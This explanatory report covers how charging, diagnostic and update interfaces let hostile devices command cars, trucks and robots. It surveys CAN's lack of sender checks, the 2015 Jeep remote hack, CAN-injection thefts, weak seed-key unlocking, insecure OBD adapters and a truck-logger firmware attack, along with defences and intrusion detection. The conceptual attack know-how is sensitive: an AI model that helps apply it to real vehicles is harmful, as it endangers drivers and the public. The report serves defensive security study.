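# How charging, diagnostic and update connections can let one robot or vehicle take over another

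## Why service connections carry so much authority

In this report, a "machine" is a robot, car, truck, farm implement or vehicle charger, all of which contain computers that can move or power something in the physical world. Besides its everyday controls, a machine has service interfaces, which are connections for its upkeep, such as a charging socket, a port where a mechanic plugs in a tester, a Bluetooth link for first-time setup, or a channel for new software. These often carry more authority than a steering wheel or a remote control. For example, while a driver can press the brake pedal, a workshop computer may be able to switch off a single brake for a test or replace the program that runs it.

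Security researchers have studied for more than fifteen years what happens when a service connection links a machine to a hostile device. That device may itself be a machine, such as a charger, a trailer or a second robot. A takeover occurs when it gains the ability to command the first machine's movement or replace its software without the owner's permission.

### From a command to a movement

When an operator taps a spot on a map to send a four-legged robot there, a planning program picks the route. A motion program on the robot's main computer turns the route into foot placements and joint positions. It sends these over an internal network to the control units, small computers that each run one function, such as the motor in one joint. The control unit sets the current to the motor, which moves the leg. The motor is the actuator, the part that turns a command into physical action. Sensors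 feed the result back, and the cycle repeats. According to Sabouri (2026) in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, the balancing loop of such robots runs 100 to 1000 times a second, which leaves one to ten milliseconds for each correction.

Humanoids follow much the same pattern. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of humanoid security, divides the robot into seven layers. A command to move passes from decision-making through middleware (the software that passes messages between programs) and real-time control to the motors. Cars have no single main computer in this sense. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) cited an estimate of up to 70 control units in a luxury car. Most cars link these units by some form of Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared wiring and message format. Each unit can reach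 every other, at least indirectly, and CAN has no built-in check on who sent a message.

Checks on who may give orders tend to sit near the top of this path. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), its four-legged robot Spot requires a user account before anyone can power it on or drive it. But Sabouri points out that authentication at one layer does not automatically extend to the next. A service interface that joins the path below the login therefore has no login unless its designers added a separate one.

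### Where upkeep joins the path

Diagnostic tools usually connect at a low level of a machine's control system. US rules require cars to have a standard diagnostic port, which, according to Checkoway and colleagues, typically gives direct access to the car's key CAN networks. Mechanics use the port to read faults and reprogram control units.

Setup connections tend to lead to the robot's main computer. A new robot does not have its owner's Wi-Fi password, so a phone may send it over Bluetooth. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) lists the start-up order of one Unitree humanoid. A master program starts the network-setup and update services first, then Bluetooth, then the services that estimate the robot's state and switch between kinds of motion. The same program can therefore start both maintenance and movement services, though this does not prove that a flaw in the Bluetooth service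 would give anyone control of the legs.

Charging connections often carry data as well as power. Perry (2025), in *Electric Charger Research*, describes an electric car's charging cable as functionally a network interface, because the car and charger can exchange data over it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Dock* (2020) lists an Ethernet connection for downloading data as a feature of Spot's charging station. Whether such a link can reach the motors depends on what the designers connected it to.

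Updates can change how a machine responds to commands because they replace its firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. A motor controller with new firmware may obey different commands or ignore its old limits. Supporting updates can also add connections that driving doesn't require. Checkoway and colleagues found that some carmakers had wired the CD player into the CAN network simply so that one maintenance path could update the firmware of every control unit.

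### Why designers made the access so broad

Some failures can also disable a machine's ordinary controls. If the battery dies halfway through an update, the main computer may not start again. There is then no login screen and no list of accounts to check a password against, but someone still has to be able to load working software. Designers therefore put recovery functions at a lower level, where they work even when the main software doesn't. Factories have the same need because a blank circuit board has no login system yet.

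Independent repairers may also need access to a vehicle. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US road-safety regulator, notes that an average vehicle stays on the road for over a decade and needs regular maintenance. The agency asks manufacturers for strong protection that does not unduly shut out independent repairers whom the owner has authorized. It acknowledges that this balance is not easy to strike, but says manufacturers should not use security to justify limiting repair, or repair access to justify weak security.

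A manufacturer can still guard the recovery route. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports that the main computer of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, has a USB recovery mode that let anyone with a cable read and rewrite all of its storage without authentication. The robot did not enforce secure boot, a start-up check that lets a device run only software signed by an approved party, so its owner could not confirm that its software was still genuine.

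Spot also needs repair or recovery at times, but its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, describes a different arrangement. The robot checks its software at every stage of start-up and returns to the last working release if an update is interrupted. The company also keeps a remote service login for repairs, which it says its staff use only with the customer's consent and with short-lived credentials specific to one robot. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the Go2, because it comes from the company itself, whereas outside researchers examined the Go2. Still, the two cases suggest that giving a service connection deep access doesn't require leaving that access unchecked.

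### When touching the machine counted as permission

For a long time, the safeguard on these connections was that someone had to be physically present to use them. Checkoway and colleagues explain the reasoning that anyone who could get close enough to a car to alter its computers could also do serious damage by hand. The same group had earlier shown that a device on a car's internal network could override the brakes and the engine, and critics replied that a person with that access could just cut the brake lines. The researchers called the criticism justifiable, and it still seems right for a lone saboteur beside one parked car.

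The argument weakens when the device connected to the port is a computer that connects to many cars. A workshop laptop, for example, is usually online and connects to one vehicle after another, so an intruder who infects it does not have to go near any of them. The 2011 paper also warned that a compromised charger might reach any car connected to it, but did not test this possibility.

Some drivers leave a small adapter in the diagnostic port so that an insurer can track how they drive. If the adapter has a radio, the port can be reached from outside the locked vehicle. NHTSA warns that a poorly protected add-on of this kind could be used to influence safety-critical systems, even if its own purpose has nothing to do with safety. The agency also says that hiding the connectors or pins that developers use is not sufficient protection.

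Automatic docking may involve no person at all. An operator or a program tells Spot to dock, and the robot then detects the nearby dock, settles onto it and powers itself off, according to Boston Dynamics' developer documentation. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that the humanoid Figure 03 has wireless charging coils in its feet. Nobody has to plug in a cable. Robots are also moving out of the buildings that used to protect them. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less" because anyone in a hospital or a public venue can walk up to one.

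European law has begun to reflect this. The European Union's Machinery Regulation has a rule on batteries with automatic charging that covers the risk of a machine hitting someone while driving itself to the charging station. The regulation also requires that connecting another device to a machine "does not lead to a hazardous situation", as quoted in *Safety meets Cybersecurity*, from the electronics company Phoenix Contact. It will apply from 20 January 2027, according to a webinar announcement from the Swedish research institute RISE.

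Physical access still helps an attacker. Boston Dynamics says it built Spot to resist most attackers with only brief physical access, but that someone with a stolen robot and unlimited time might find new ways into its data.

### A robot arrives at a charging dock

If physical presence no longer proves permission, robots need another way to establish it. A delivery robot might find its charging dock by a printed marker, like those on Spot's docks, but anyone who sees the marker could print a copy. If the dock also has a data connection, the robot needs authentication, which proves what it has connected to, and authorization, which sets what that device may do.

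The proof depends on a key, a long number used in a calculation whose result nobody can produce without it. In the simplest arrangement, the robot and the dock hold the same secret key. This works for one robot and one dock, but if every dock the manufacturer sells holds that key, someone who dismantles one dock can get the key for all of them. NHTSA advises against this kind of design in cars, saying that a credential taken from one vehicle should not give access to another.

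A pair of keys avoids the problem. The dock has a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. The robot sends the dock a random number, and the dock uses its private key to produce a signature for that number. The robot then uses the public key to check that the signature was made from that number with the matching private key. Because the number is new each time, an impostor can't reuse a recording of an earlier exchange.

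The robot still has to learn which public key belongs to the right dock. It can learn this from a certificate, a signed document that ties a public key to an identity such as "dock 12 at the north depot". The certificate is signed by an authority whose public key the manufacturer stored in the robot at the factory. Spot instead presents its own certificate, issued by Boston Dynamics, which any tablet or attached device is supposed to check.

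Once the robot has verified that it is connected to dock 12, authorization determines what the dock may do. The owner's rules might let it supply current and collect the day's maps, but not steer the robot or change its settings. These limits matter most when dock 12 is genuine but infected. An infected dock still has its private key and can produce valid signatures, so authentication alone would not stop it.

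On Spot, for example, an administrator account can configure the robot, while an ordinary user account can only operate it. An attached device, such as a camera, registers with its own password, and a logged-in user must approve it before the robot recognizes it. The device receives a renewable 12-hour access pass.

Signatures protect files as well as communications. Boston Dynamics signs each software release, and Spot verifies the signature before installing anything. In the imaginary depot, the same method would let dock 12 deliver an update without being authorized to create one, because the robot would check the manufacturer's signature on the file regardless of who delivered it.

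### What counts as a takeover

Takeover covers commanding a machine's movement and replacing its software. Copying the pictures from a robot's camera is data theft, and charging a car on a stranger's account is billing fraud. Making a machine or its supporting service stop working is disruption. Perry describes two flaws that could wholly or partly disable open-source software for managing chargers, but this kind of denial of service doesn't give anyone control of a car.

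Takeover, data theft and disruption are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Checkoway and colleagues used a compromised unit in their test car to record conversations in the cabin, unlock the doors and start the engine, so the same compromise led to both data theft and takeover. The word "takeover" describes what an intruder gained, which is a poor guide to how much harm followed, because disruption can hurt people too. Sabouri estimates that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs, and that a 50-kilogram robot moving at three metres a second carries about 225 joules, enough to injure someone severely.

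Published cases differ so much in their hardware that it helps to put the same four questions to each:

1. Can another machine reach the interface? A socket behind a bolted panel is a different matter from a radio that answers anything within range.
2. Does the interface check the sender? A password that is identical on every unit sold hardly counts as a check.
3. Does it lead to actuators or firmware? Some connections end at a computer that can do no more than report a battery level.
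4. Can the affected machine reach the next one? If it can, one infection may become many, as with the robot flaws that Sabouri describes as able to spread by Bluetooth.

A single design can protect some connections more than others. Devices attached to Boston Dynamics' Spot can reach the robot over its onboard network. The company says that Spot requires credentials for nearly everything and accepts only signed software, but that there is no firewall between attached devices. Each device therefore has to protect itself from the others.

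## The internal network that does not check who is speaking

The control units in most cars face a harder version of the problem Spot's attached devices have, because they share a CAN network that does not check who sent a message. A device that reaches this network through a service interface can therefore send messages that appear to come from the car's own parts.

### What a message contains

Bosch, the German parts maker, developed CAN in the 1980s to cut the weight and cost of car wiring. Designers connect all the units that exchange data to one shared pair of wires, instead of running a separate cable between every two. Units signal with the difference in voltage between the two wires. Electrical noise tends to disturb both wires equally, so the difference changes little even near an engine.

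When the unit that measures wheel speed has a new reading, it waits until the wires are idle and then sends a frame, CAN's term for a single message. The frame is a broadcast, so every other unit on the network receives it at practically the same moment. *Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle CAN Networks* (Ghadi and Mohd, 2026) explains that each unit uses a filter to keep the frames relevant to its job and discard the rest. The brake unit might use the wheel speed while the window unit ignores it.

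The main parts of a standard frame, with the sizes given by Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, in *A survey of learning-based intrusion detection systems for in-vehicle networks*, are:

| Part of the frame | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 bit | Marks the beginning of a frame |
| Identifier | 11 bits (29 in the extended format) | Labels the content and sets its priority |
| Length code | 4 bits | Gives the number of data bytes |
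| Data | 0 to 8 bytes | Carries the reading or command |
| Error check | 15 bits | Lets receivers find transmission errors |
| Acknowledgement | 1 bit | Lets receivers confirm an intact frame |

The sender calculates the error check from the bits before it, and each receiver repeats the calculation. If noise has flipped a bit, the results differ and the receivers reject the frame. If the frame is intact, they put a 0 in the acknowledgement slot, which the sender had left as a 1. The 0 shows that at least one unit received the frame correctly, but not which unit, or whether it used the contents.

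### How two messages share the wires

When two units start sending at the same instant, CAN uses arbitration, which compares their identifiers and lets the message with the lower number go first. This works because a unit sends a 0 by driving the voltages on the wires apart and a 1 by leaving them alone, so a 0 overrides a 1 when both are sent together.

Take two frames with the identifiers 0x100 and 0x200 (the "0x" marks a number in base 16). Written as 11 bits, they are:

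- 0x100 = 001 0000 0000
- 0x200 = 010 0000 0000

Both units send a 0 as their first bit, and neither detects a conflict. Then the first unit sends another 0 while the second sends a 1, and the wires carry the 0. The second unit, which compares every bit it sends with what is on the wires, finds the mismatch and stops. Frame 0x100 continues undamaged and without delay, and the second unit tries again once the wires are idle.

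For this to work, a bit has to reach every unit before the comparison is due. Ghadi and Mohd give the limit as half the duration of one bit, which is half a microsecond at a million bits a second. The maximum length of a CAN network therefore falls as its speed rises.

Engineers give the most urgent messages the lowest identifiers. But a faulty or hostile unit can hold up all the others by continuously sending high-priority frames, though this would disrupt the machine rather than take it over.

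### A label is not a signature

The identifier on the wheel-speed frame marks its contents as a wheel speed, but doesn't prove that the wheel-speed unit sent the frame. Normally only that unit uses the identifier, because the manufacturer programmed the car that way. CAN doesn't enforce this, so any unit can send a frame with any identifier.

The error check doesn't expose false frames, because any device can compute a valid check without knowing a secret. Detecting false frames requires something like a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but a frame with eight bytes of data leaves little room for one.

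Carmakers have a confidential file that lists what each identifier and data value means. Its secrecy slows outsiders down, but Checkoway and colleagues still worked out which messages controlled the lights, locks, brakes and engine of their test car. The newest version of the network, CAN XL, has an optional security layer that authenticates and encrypts messages. But according to Ghadi and Mohd, most vehicles remain compatible with the older versions and still have those versions' weaknesses.

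### From a plugged-in device to a remote attack

Before 2010, researchers had sent false messages to isolated car parts in the laboratory. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), by Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego, tested a whole car. The brake override that critics compared to cutting the brake lines came from this study, and it worked even on individual brakes. Althunayyan and colleagues note that the team also operated the radio and various body functions by recording genuine frames and resending them, which worked because the car could not recognize an old message.

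Many of the same researchers then looked for ways to break into a car without touching it. For the 2011 study, they used two mid-priced sedans of the same model, each with fewer than 30 control units on several CAN networks. Checkoway and colleagues got in through the CD player, the hands-free Bluetooth, the built-in cellular connection and a dealership tool for the diagnostic port. Each route gave them control of all the car's systems.

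It mattered little which CAN network the researchers reached first, because a few control units were connected to more than one and passed messages between them. People in the industry told the researchers that manufacturers had often separated the networks for bandwidth and ease of integration. The researchers had once supposed that the purpose was security, such as keeping the radio apart from the brakes. They could not say how far their results applied to other models, but at least 100,000 sedans of the model they tested were built in the same year.

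In a 2015 demonstration, Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive interfered with a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a Wired reporter drove it on a highway (Fortune, 2015). Valasek and Miller (2015) stressed in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that the method worked on an unmodified 2014 Jeep. They entered through the entertainment system, which had a cellular connection, and from there reached the CAN networks.

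The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), an advisory from a US organization that coordinates the handling of software flaws, relays Wired's account of what the researchers could do to the Jeep. They could disable the transmission, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to get it back. At lower speeds they could shut off the engine, brake abruptly or disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

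Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days of the news. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the cellular carrier closed the open connection on July 22, which the company said immediately removed the long-range risk. Repairing the cars took far longer because owners had to install a software update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. The update also addressed short-range wireless flaws. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about 75% of the vehicles had been repaired by spring 2016 and nearly 99% by summer 2017.

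These measures closed the way in, but the brakes and transmission still had no way to check who had sent a command. The CERT Coordination Center called fixing flaws as they turn up "necessary but insufficient" and advised manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment, diagnostic and remote connections, or at least to limit access carefully. A gateway between the networks can do this. At the time of the recall, Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no real case of anyone unlawfully hacking one of its vehicles remotely.

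### What car thieves made of it

Criminals have exploited CAN's lack of a sender check, though they needed physical access to the car. Ian Tabor, a cybersecurity researcher, noticed damage near a headlight of his Toyota RAV4 and at first took it for vandalism. Thieves had been trying to reach the wiring, and they stole the car a few weeks later.

Researchers call the method CAN injection. Toyota GB, the carmaker's British arm, confirms that thieves connect a device to the network from outside the locked vehicle, and that its signals can open the doors and let the car start without a key. The company says the device sells for roughly £2,500 to £4,000 and that cases seem to have risen significantly from 2019–2020. The device doesn't drive the car away, so this takeover is more limited than the Jeep demonstration, but it is stronger evidence of criminal demand.

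Ken Tindell of Canis Automotive Labs, writing for the industry association CAN in Automation, explained that the radio link between the key and the car has sophisticated cryptographic protection. After the car verifies the key, however, the key's receiver sends the result to the engine and door units in an unprotected CAN message, which any device on the wires can imitate.

Toyota GB says it introduced stronger security hardware on the most targeted Lexus models in October 2021 and on Toyotas in October 2022, and that thefts of those models then dropped significantly. It gives no figures, and its policy is not to disclose theft data. For some older cars, it offers a metal plate that blocks access to the electronics and a "gateway blocker" that protects the front section of the CAN wiring while the car is off.

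Owners may have to pay for these, whereas Fiat Chrysler's repair was free. The difference is partly legal. Toyota GB explains that a British recall requires a defect that could injure someone, and that theft doesn't qualify.

Tindell told Kelley Blue Book, a US car-buying guide, that thieves can steal some models from other manufacturers in a similar way. He expected a quick software fix to work only until the device's designer responded to it. He thought a lasting fix would require "zero-trust" techniques, in which a unit doesn't accept a message merely because it came from inside the car.

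### Monitoring the network for false messages

Replacing the network in millions of existing cars is hard, so many researchers have tried to detect false messages on the old one. An intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Signature-based systems search for the patterns of known attacks, while anomaly-based systems flag departures from a model of normal traffic.

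Regular timing makes CAN fairly suitable for intrusion detection. If the wheel-speed frame normally appears every 10 milliseconds and a hostile device adds its own copies, the frames will appear too often. A detector that examines only identifiers and their timing needs little computing power, but Althunayyan and colleagues point out that it can miss false data sent under a normal identifier. Other detectors therefore examine the data as well.

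Some researchers try to identify the sender from the electrical signal rather than the message, since each unit's transmitter produces slightly different voltages. Xun and colleagues built a detector of this type that reached 98.9% accuracy on signals from two car models, according to Ghadi and Mohd. This method probably comes as close to identifying the sender as a detector can without any change to CAN.

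Ghadi and Mohd reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that detectors based on conventional machine learning generally had reported accuracies of about 96% to 100%. Most deep learning detectors exceeded 98%, although some that trained without labelled attacks fell to around 80%. The main approaches often differed by only one to three percentage points.

The survey rightly treats these results with suspicion, because so many near-perfect scores may mean that the test data are too easy. Researchers often record traffic from one car, add a few crude types of attack and test the detector on more data of the same kind. The attacks are usually fixed in advance, so the tests don't show how well the detector would work against an intruder who knew about it and tried to avoid it. Of the 86 papers that Althunayyan and colleagues selected, 38 dealt only with known attacks and just 11 with both known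 and unknown ones.

Tests on complete vehicles are rare, partly because they are dangerous and raise legal problems. Many detectors have run only on desktop computers, which are much more powerful than the small processors in a car. Detectors must also be fast. On a network carrying 2,000 frames a second, a detector has half a millisecond to check each one. One system that Sun and colleagues tested with traffic from an XPeng G9, an electric car, took 0.69 milliseconds per message, so it would fall behind if it checked every frame in turn. Another, called CANLP, took 0.049 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. That is fast enough, but it doesn't show how well the detector would perform on the road.

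### Two false alarms a second

Even a very accurate detector can produce too many alerts to manage. Al Isawi and colleagues tested a detector on data from a real electric vehicle and reported 99.68% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flagged one in every thousand normal frames.

Suppose this rate held on a network with 2,000 frames a second. That is a plausible load, since a full frame is about 110 bits long and 2,000 of them would occupy less than a quarter of a network running at a million bits a second. The sum is then:

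2,000 frames per second × 0.001 = 2 false alarms per second

The detector would raise 7,200 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving. If an intruder sent 100 false frames in that hour and the detector caught every one, only about one alert in 73 would be genuine. CANova, a detector with a reported false-positive rate of 0.04%, would produce almost one false alarm a second at this network load.

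The system would raise far fewer false alarms if, for example, it waited until it had flagged three frames in a row with the same identifier. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. At 2,000 frames a second, that would produce about one false alarm every six days of continuous driving.

Real errors are unlikely to be so independent. An emergency stop or an icy road can make many normal frames look strange at once, and the detector may then flag all of them. Grouping also delays the alarm. If a frame appears every 10 milliseconds, the third one arrives 20 milliseconds after the first. An attack that needs only one or two frames would never trigger the alarm.

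A faster detector would not solve this entirely. CAN broadcasts every frame, so the brake unit receives a false command at the same time as the detector and may act on it before the detector raises an alert. An alert can still help an engineer find out what happened, or prompt the car to warn its driver and slow down. But it can't recall the command, and if the car automatically disabled functions at every alert, false alarms would disable them too. To stop the first false command, the brake unit, or something between it and the sender, must be able to reject it.

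### Which of this applies to robots

Some manufacturers connect the motors in a robot's joints with CAN, while others use EtherCAT, an industrial network based on Ethernet, or simpler serial wiring. The programs on a robot's main computers usually exchange messages over ordinary Ethernet or Wi-Fi, and one robot may combine several of these networks. Drones and satellites also use CAN. Ghadi and Mohd include a detector designed for satellites whose test data came partly from UAVCAN, a CAN-based system for drones.

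Where a robot uses ordinary CAN, its frames have the same weakness as a car's. To move an arm or a leg, an outsider would still need a route to that network, and the motor controller might have checks of its own. The detection results from cars are even harder to apply to a walking robot, because its traffic looks nothing like a sedan's. Its balance corrections may also come only a millisecond apart, so an alarm that took 20 milliseconds could arrive after the robot had started to fall. The car studies don't show whether a robot's joint motors check the sender when they run on EtherCAT or serial wiring, but they are a good reason to test it.

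## Diagnostic ports and the devices left plugged into them

Manufacturers program a car's control units to accept commands from a mechanic's tester, so the tester doesn't have to imitate one of the car's own parts, as a hostile device on the network usually does. Most control units use Unified Diagnostic Services (UDS), a set of requests and replies that works over CAN, Ethernet and other networks. *From ECU to VSOC* (Yekta, Loza and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 types of request. The standard that defines them, ISO's *Road vehicles — Unified diagnostic services (UDS)* (2026), covers reading live sensor data, clearing fault records, controlling actuators and much else.

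### What happens in a diagnostic session

A control unit starts in a default session, which needs no login. To do more, the mechanic's tester requests a different session and then regularly sends a short message to show that it is still connected. If the mechanic unplugs the tester, the messages stop and the unit returns to the default session.

Suppose a truck arrives at a workshop with a brake warning light on. The mechanic reads the fault code, which points to a valve, and then tells the brake unit to open that valve and listens for escaping air. After fitting a new valve, the mechanic may need to change a setting or install newer firmware. Each of these jobs carries a different risk, and manufacturers decide what access each one needs. Gardiner and Ohr (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Seed-Key Exchange Guide*, written for the US trucking association NMFTA, and Pełechaty and Konieczny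 (2024), in *Analysis of security vulnerabilities in vehicle on-board diagnostic systems*, describe roughly this arrangement:

| Job | Example | Typical access |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Emissions fault codes | Open to any tester |
| Testing | Opening one brake valve | Unlocked session |
| Changing settings | Altering an oil-pressure limit | Unlocked session, sometimes a higher engineering level |
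| Replacing firmware | Loading a new program | The highest level, sometimes with a password as well |

Some legitimate jobs are dangerous in themselves. *Analysis of the DoIP Protocol for Security Vulnerabilities* (2022) notes that some special repairs require a workshop to temporarily switch off a safety function such as the brakes. An intruder who prevented that function from being switched back on would leave the vehicle unsafe to drive.

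The control unit's software can refuse requests that the session doesn't permit. The *Specification of Diagnostic Communication Manager* from AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardizes vehicle software, requires a unit to reject any request that its current security level doesn't allow. Manufacturers can add further conditions, which might include the vehicle standing still.

Pełechaty and Konieczny found a vehicle in which this separation had failed. Ten of its control units accepted a request for an extended session through the channel open to every emissions tester. They stopped their normal work, and the engine would no longer start. The researchers blamed a software bug. The failure disabled the vehicle without giving anyone control of it, but it shows that restricting a session protects a vehicle only if the control units properly check requests to enter it.

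### One secret for a whole product line

The older way to unlock a session is a UDS service called Security Access. The control unit sends the tester a random number, the "seed". The tester puts the seed through a secret calculation and returns the result, the "key". The unit does the same calculation and unlocks the session if the two results match.

In a toy version, the secret might be "multiply by 3 and add 7", so a seed of 20 gives the key 67. Anyone who saw that exchange and one more, say 10 and 37, could work out the rule. Real calculations are harder to guess, but the tester and the control unit must both contain them. Taking apart one device therefore exposes all the others that use the same secret, as with the shared dock key. Gardiner and Ohr call this "break once, use everywhere". They say the method was meant to prevent piracy, not cyberattacks.

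Van den Herrewegen and Garcia (2018), in *Beneath the Bonnet*, recovered three such calculations from the firmware of four major carmakers' control units. Pełechaty and Konieczny initially failed to unlock some of the units they tested. They later succeeded, despite those units' other defenses, by using what they had learned from weaker units in which the same manufacturer had used the same secret calculation.

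The seed also has to be unpredictable and long. One unit in the same study used seeds of only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. The unit permitted five requests a second, so an attacker who had recorded the answer to one seed could expect to see that seed again, and reuse the answer, after about 3.6 hours on average. With 32 bits, the average wait would be about 27 years.

A newer UDS service, called Authentication, avoids the shared secret by using certificates. The tester proves its identity to the control unit with a private key and a certificate signed by the manufacturer, much as the charging dock did for the robot. The unit needs only the manufacturer's public key, so someone who dismantles it finds nothing that can unlock another vehicle.

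A certificate can also state the holder's role. Security Access unlocks an access level for anyone who sends the right answer, whereas Authentication can give a repairer and a factory engineer different permissions. Daimler Truck (2024), in a document for its suppliers, lists diagnostic certificates for different users and roles. A thief who stole one tester and its private key would get that tester's permissions, but not those of every tester the company had approved.

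Both methods check the tester only when it logs in. Gardiner and Ohr warn that malicious software on a workshop laptop could wait for the genuine diagnostic program to unlock a truck, then use the open session. Pełechaty and Konieczny add that the industry's usual method for authenticating messages between control units doesn't cover messages from a tester. Manufacturers could design their own protection for each diagnostic message, but the two researchers say manufacturers don't do this in practice.

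The older method will be around for a long time. The June 2026 edition of the ISO standard keeps both services, and Gardiner and Ohr note that fleets typically use trucks for up to 15 years.

### Adapters that extend the port beyond the cab

In *pwnobd*, Gesteira-Miñarro, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) describe a vehicle's cabin as a security boundary because the diagnostic port is normally inside it. They also note that European Union law requires an accessible port for maintenance, so manufacturers can't leave it out.

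A wireless adapter, like an insurer's tracker, connects the car's network to devices outside the car. Many adapters receive requests from a phone app over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi and pass them to that network. The car receives the same electrical signals whether a request comes from the owner's phone or a stranger's. Unless the car has its own gateway, its safety depends on whether the adapter authenticates the phone and which messages it forwards. The port can also power the adapter while the car is parked.

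For *Plug-N-Pwned* (2020), Wen, Chen and Lin bought all 77 wireless adapters they could find on Amazon's US site in February 2019 and tested them on a real car. About 85% had no authentication when a phone connected or when its app sent a request. Fifty-two forwarded messages for functions the adapter didn't offer, so even a product sold only for reading faults might pass a control command to the car. Twenty-nine accepted a stranger's connection while the owner's phone was connected. Only two let an unauthorized person replace their firmware.

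The danger to a driver depends on the car as well as the adapters counted here. On their test car, the researchers disabled remote locking, so an owner could walk away believing the doors were locked. When they sent random messages, the warning system came on, and they stopped before causing permanent damage. They didn't show that someone could steer or brake a car through each of the 52 adapters. In a separate case from 2017, a nearby attacker could shut off a moving car's engine through Bosch's Drivelog Connector, which soon left the market.

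Wen and colleagues contacted 29 vendors in August 2019, but couldn't find contact details for the makers of 30 of the adapters. Three months later only a few had replied, and two had decided to add authentication to future versions. Three quarters of the products cost less than $30, which leaves little money for security work. The survey is seven years old, so it doesn't show what share of today's adapters have these flaws, though many old ones may still be in use.

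Professional equipment has had similar problems. *Review of the Security of Backward-Compatible Automotive Inter-ECU Communication* (2019) describes a workshop device that anyone on the same network could connect to. A worm, software that copies itself from device to device, could in principle spread among such devices at a dealership and infect the cars they were connected to.

A filter between the adapter and the car can reduce the risk without a new adapter. *Man-in-the-OBD* (2022) presents a small firewall for the port. Its designers tried it with two commercial adapters and found it surprisingly easy to apply. Wen and colleagues describe a gateway for some Chrysler models that limits unapproved devices to harmless functions such as reading data. Neither would fix the adapter's own flaws, but an intruder who took over the adapter could do much less with it.

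### The truck logger study

Many US truck drivers have to keep a device plugged into the diagnostic port. Since December 2017, federal rules have required many heavy vehicles to carry an electronic logging device, which records driving time to help prevent accidents caused by fatigue. The logger takes its data from the truck's network, often through the diagnostic port. It needs some ability to send messages, because the truck's standard suggests that the engine reports its running hours only on request.

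Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily (2024), in *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security*, examined one popular logger. Manufacturers could certify their own products for the federal register, which listed about 880 loggers. The researchers estimated that only a few tens of distinct models were in use, because many companies sold near-copies under their own names. A flaw in one product could therefore exist in several others.

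The model they studied had Wi-Fi and Bluetooth both on by default, although no reseller they examined used both. The Wi-Fi had a predictable name and a weak default password, which the team found with a simple internet search. Bluetooth accepted a connection without a password if the driver wasn't already connected. An outsider could use either radio to send any CAN message to the truck, a function that none of the resellers' apps used.

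An outsider could also replace the logger's firmware. The logger checked each new file for damage, but not for a manufacturer's signature. Anyone who altered a file could recalculate the values used in the damage check, and the logger would accept the altered file.

The researchers first tested altered firmware on a bench. They then drove a 2014 Kenworth T270 research truck along an empty airfield at about 20 miles an hour, while a passenger in a nearby car connected to the truck's logger. Replacing the firmware took about 14 seconds. Roughly 20 seconds later, the logger began sending false engine commands and the truck slowed down. For safety, the team had chosen commands that would slow the truck rather than speed it up.

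The attack took over a logger by radio and, through it, part of a moving truck's behavior. It did not replace the firmware in the truck's engine unit. The authors describe the truck and logger as two systems that might each be safe alone, because the truck had no wireless connection of its own and the logger could not command anything until someone plugged it in.

The evidence for the worm in the same paper is much weaker. The researchers chose not to build one for the commercial logger. Instead, they wrote a demonstration for development boards, which are cheap circuit boards for engineers, with the same type of chip as the logger. It searched for other boards with a name the team had chosen in advance. In a full truck lot, two boards could connect from about 120 feet apart, and under the best conditions the software copied itself in less than 30 seconds. This makes a worm that spreads between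 real loggers plausible, but the researchers didn't infect one truck from another.

Headlines about 14 million trucks went well beyond this. The paper's introduction gives that number as the total of medium and heavy trucks registered in the United States. The total includes trucks without the flawed logger and trucks with no logger at all.

Jepson and colleagues note several limits. A widespread attack would require flaws in loggers from several companies. Truck makers have added gateways since the late 2010s, so newer trucks may block messages that the 2014 Kenworth accepted. A driver can also stop an attack by unplugging the logger, though the law gives drivers a reason to leave it in.

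Gateways give only partial protection because they have to let mechanics' diagnostic traffic through. In 2022, NMFTA and several truck makers surveyed how closely control units were connected to outside access points. According to Gardiner and Ohr, many units, even in that year's trucks, were at most one step away from a diagnostic port, an accessory port or a wireless link. Many gateways also forwarded diagnostic requests. An infected logger behind such a gateway might fail to imitate the engine unit but still be able to request a diagnostic session, leaving the unlocking method as the main defense.

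The researchers told the manufacturer and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and gave them 90 days before publishing. They didn't name the product or report whether the manufacturer fixed it, so a fleet can't use the paper to check its own loggers. They recommended giving each device a different password, signing its firmware, switching off unused radios and removing its ability to send arbitrary messages. For older trucks, they suggested a separate filter at the port. They also urged regulators to consider the security risks of devices required by law. That seems fair, since a fleet can't discard a required device the way a driver can discard a risky adapter bought for convenience.

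### When the tester gives the wrong answer

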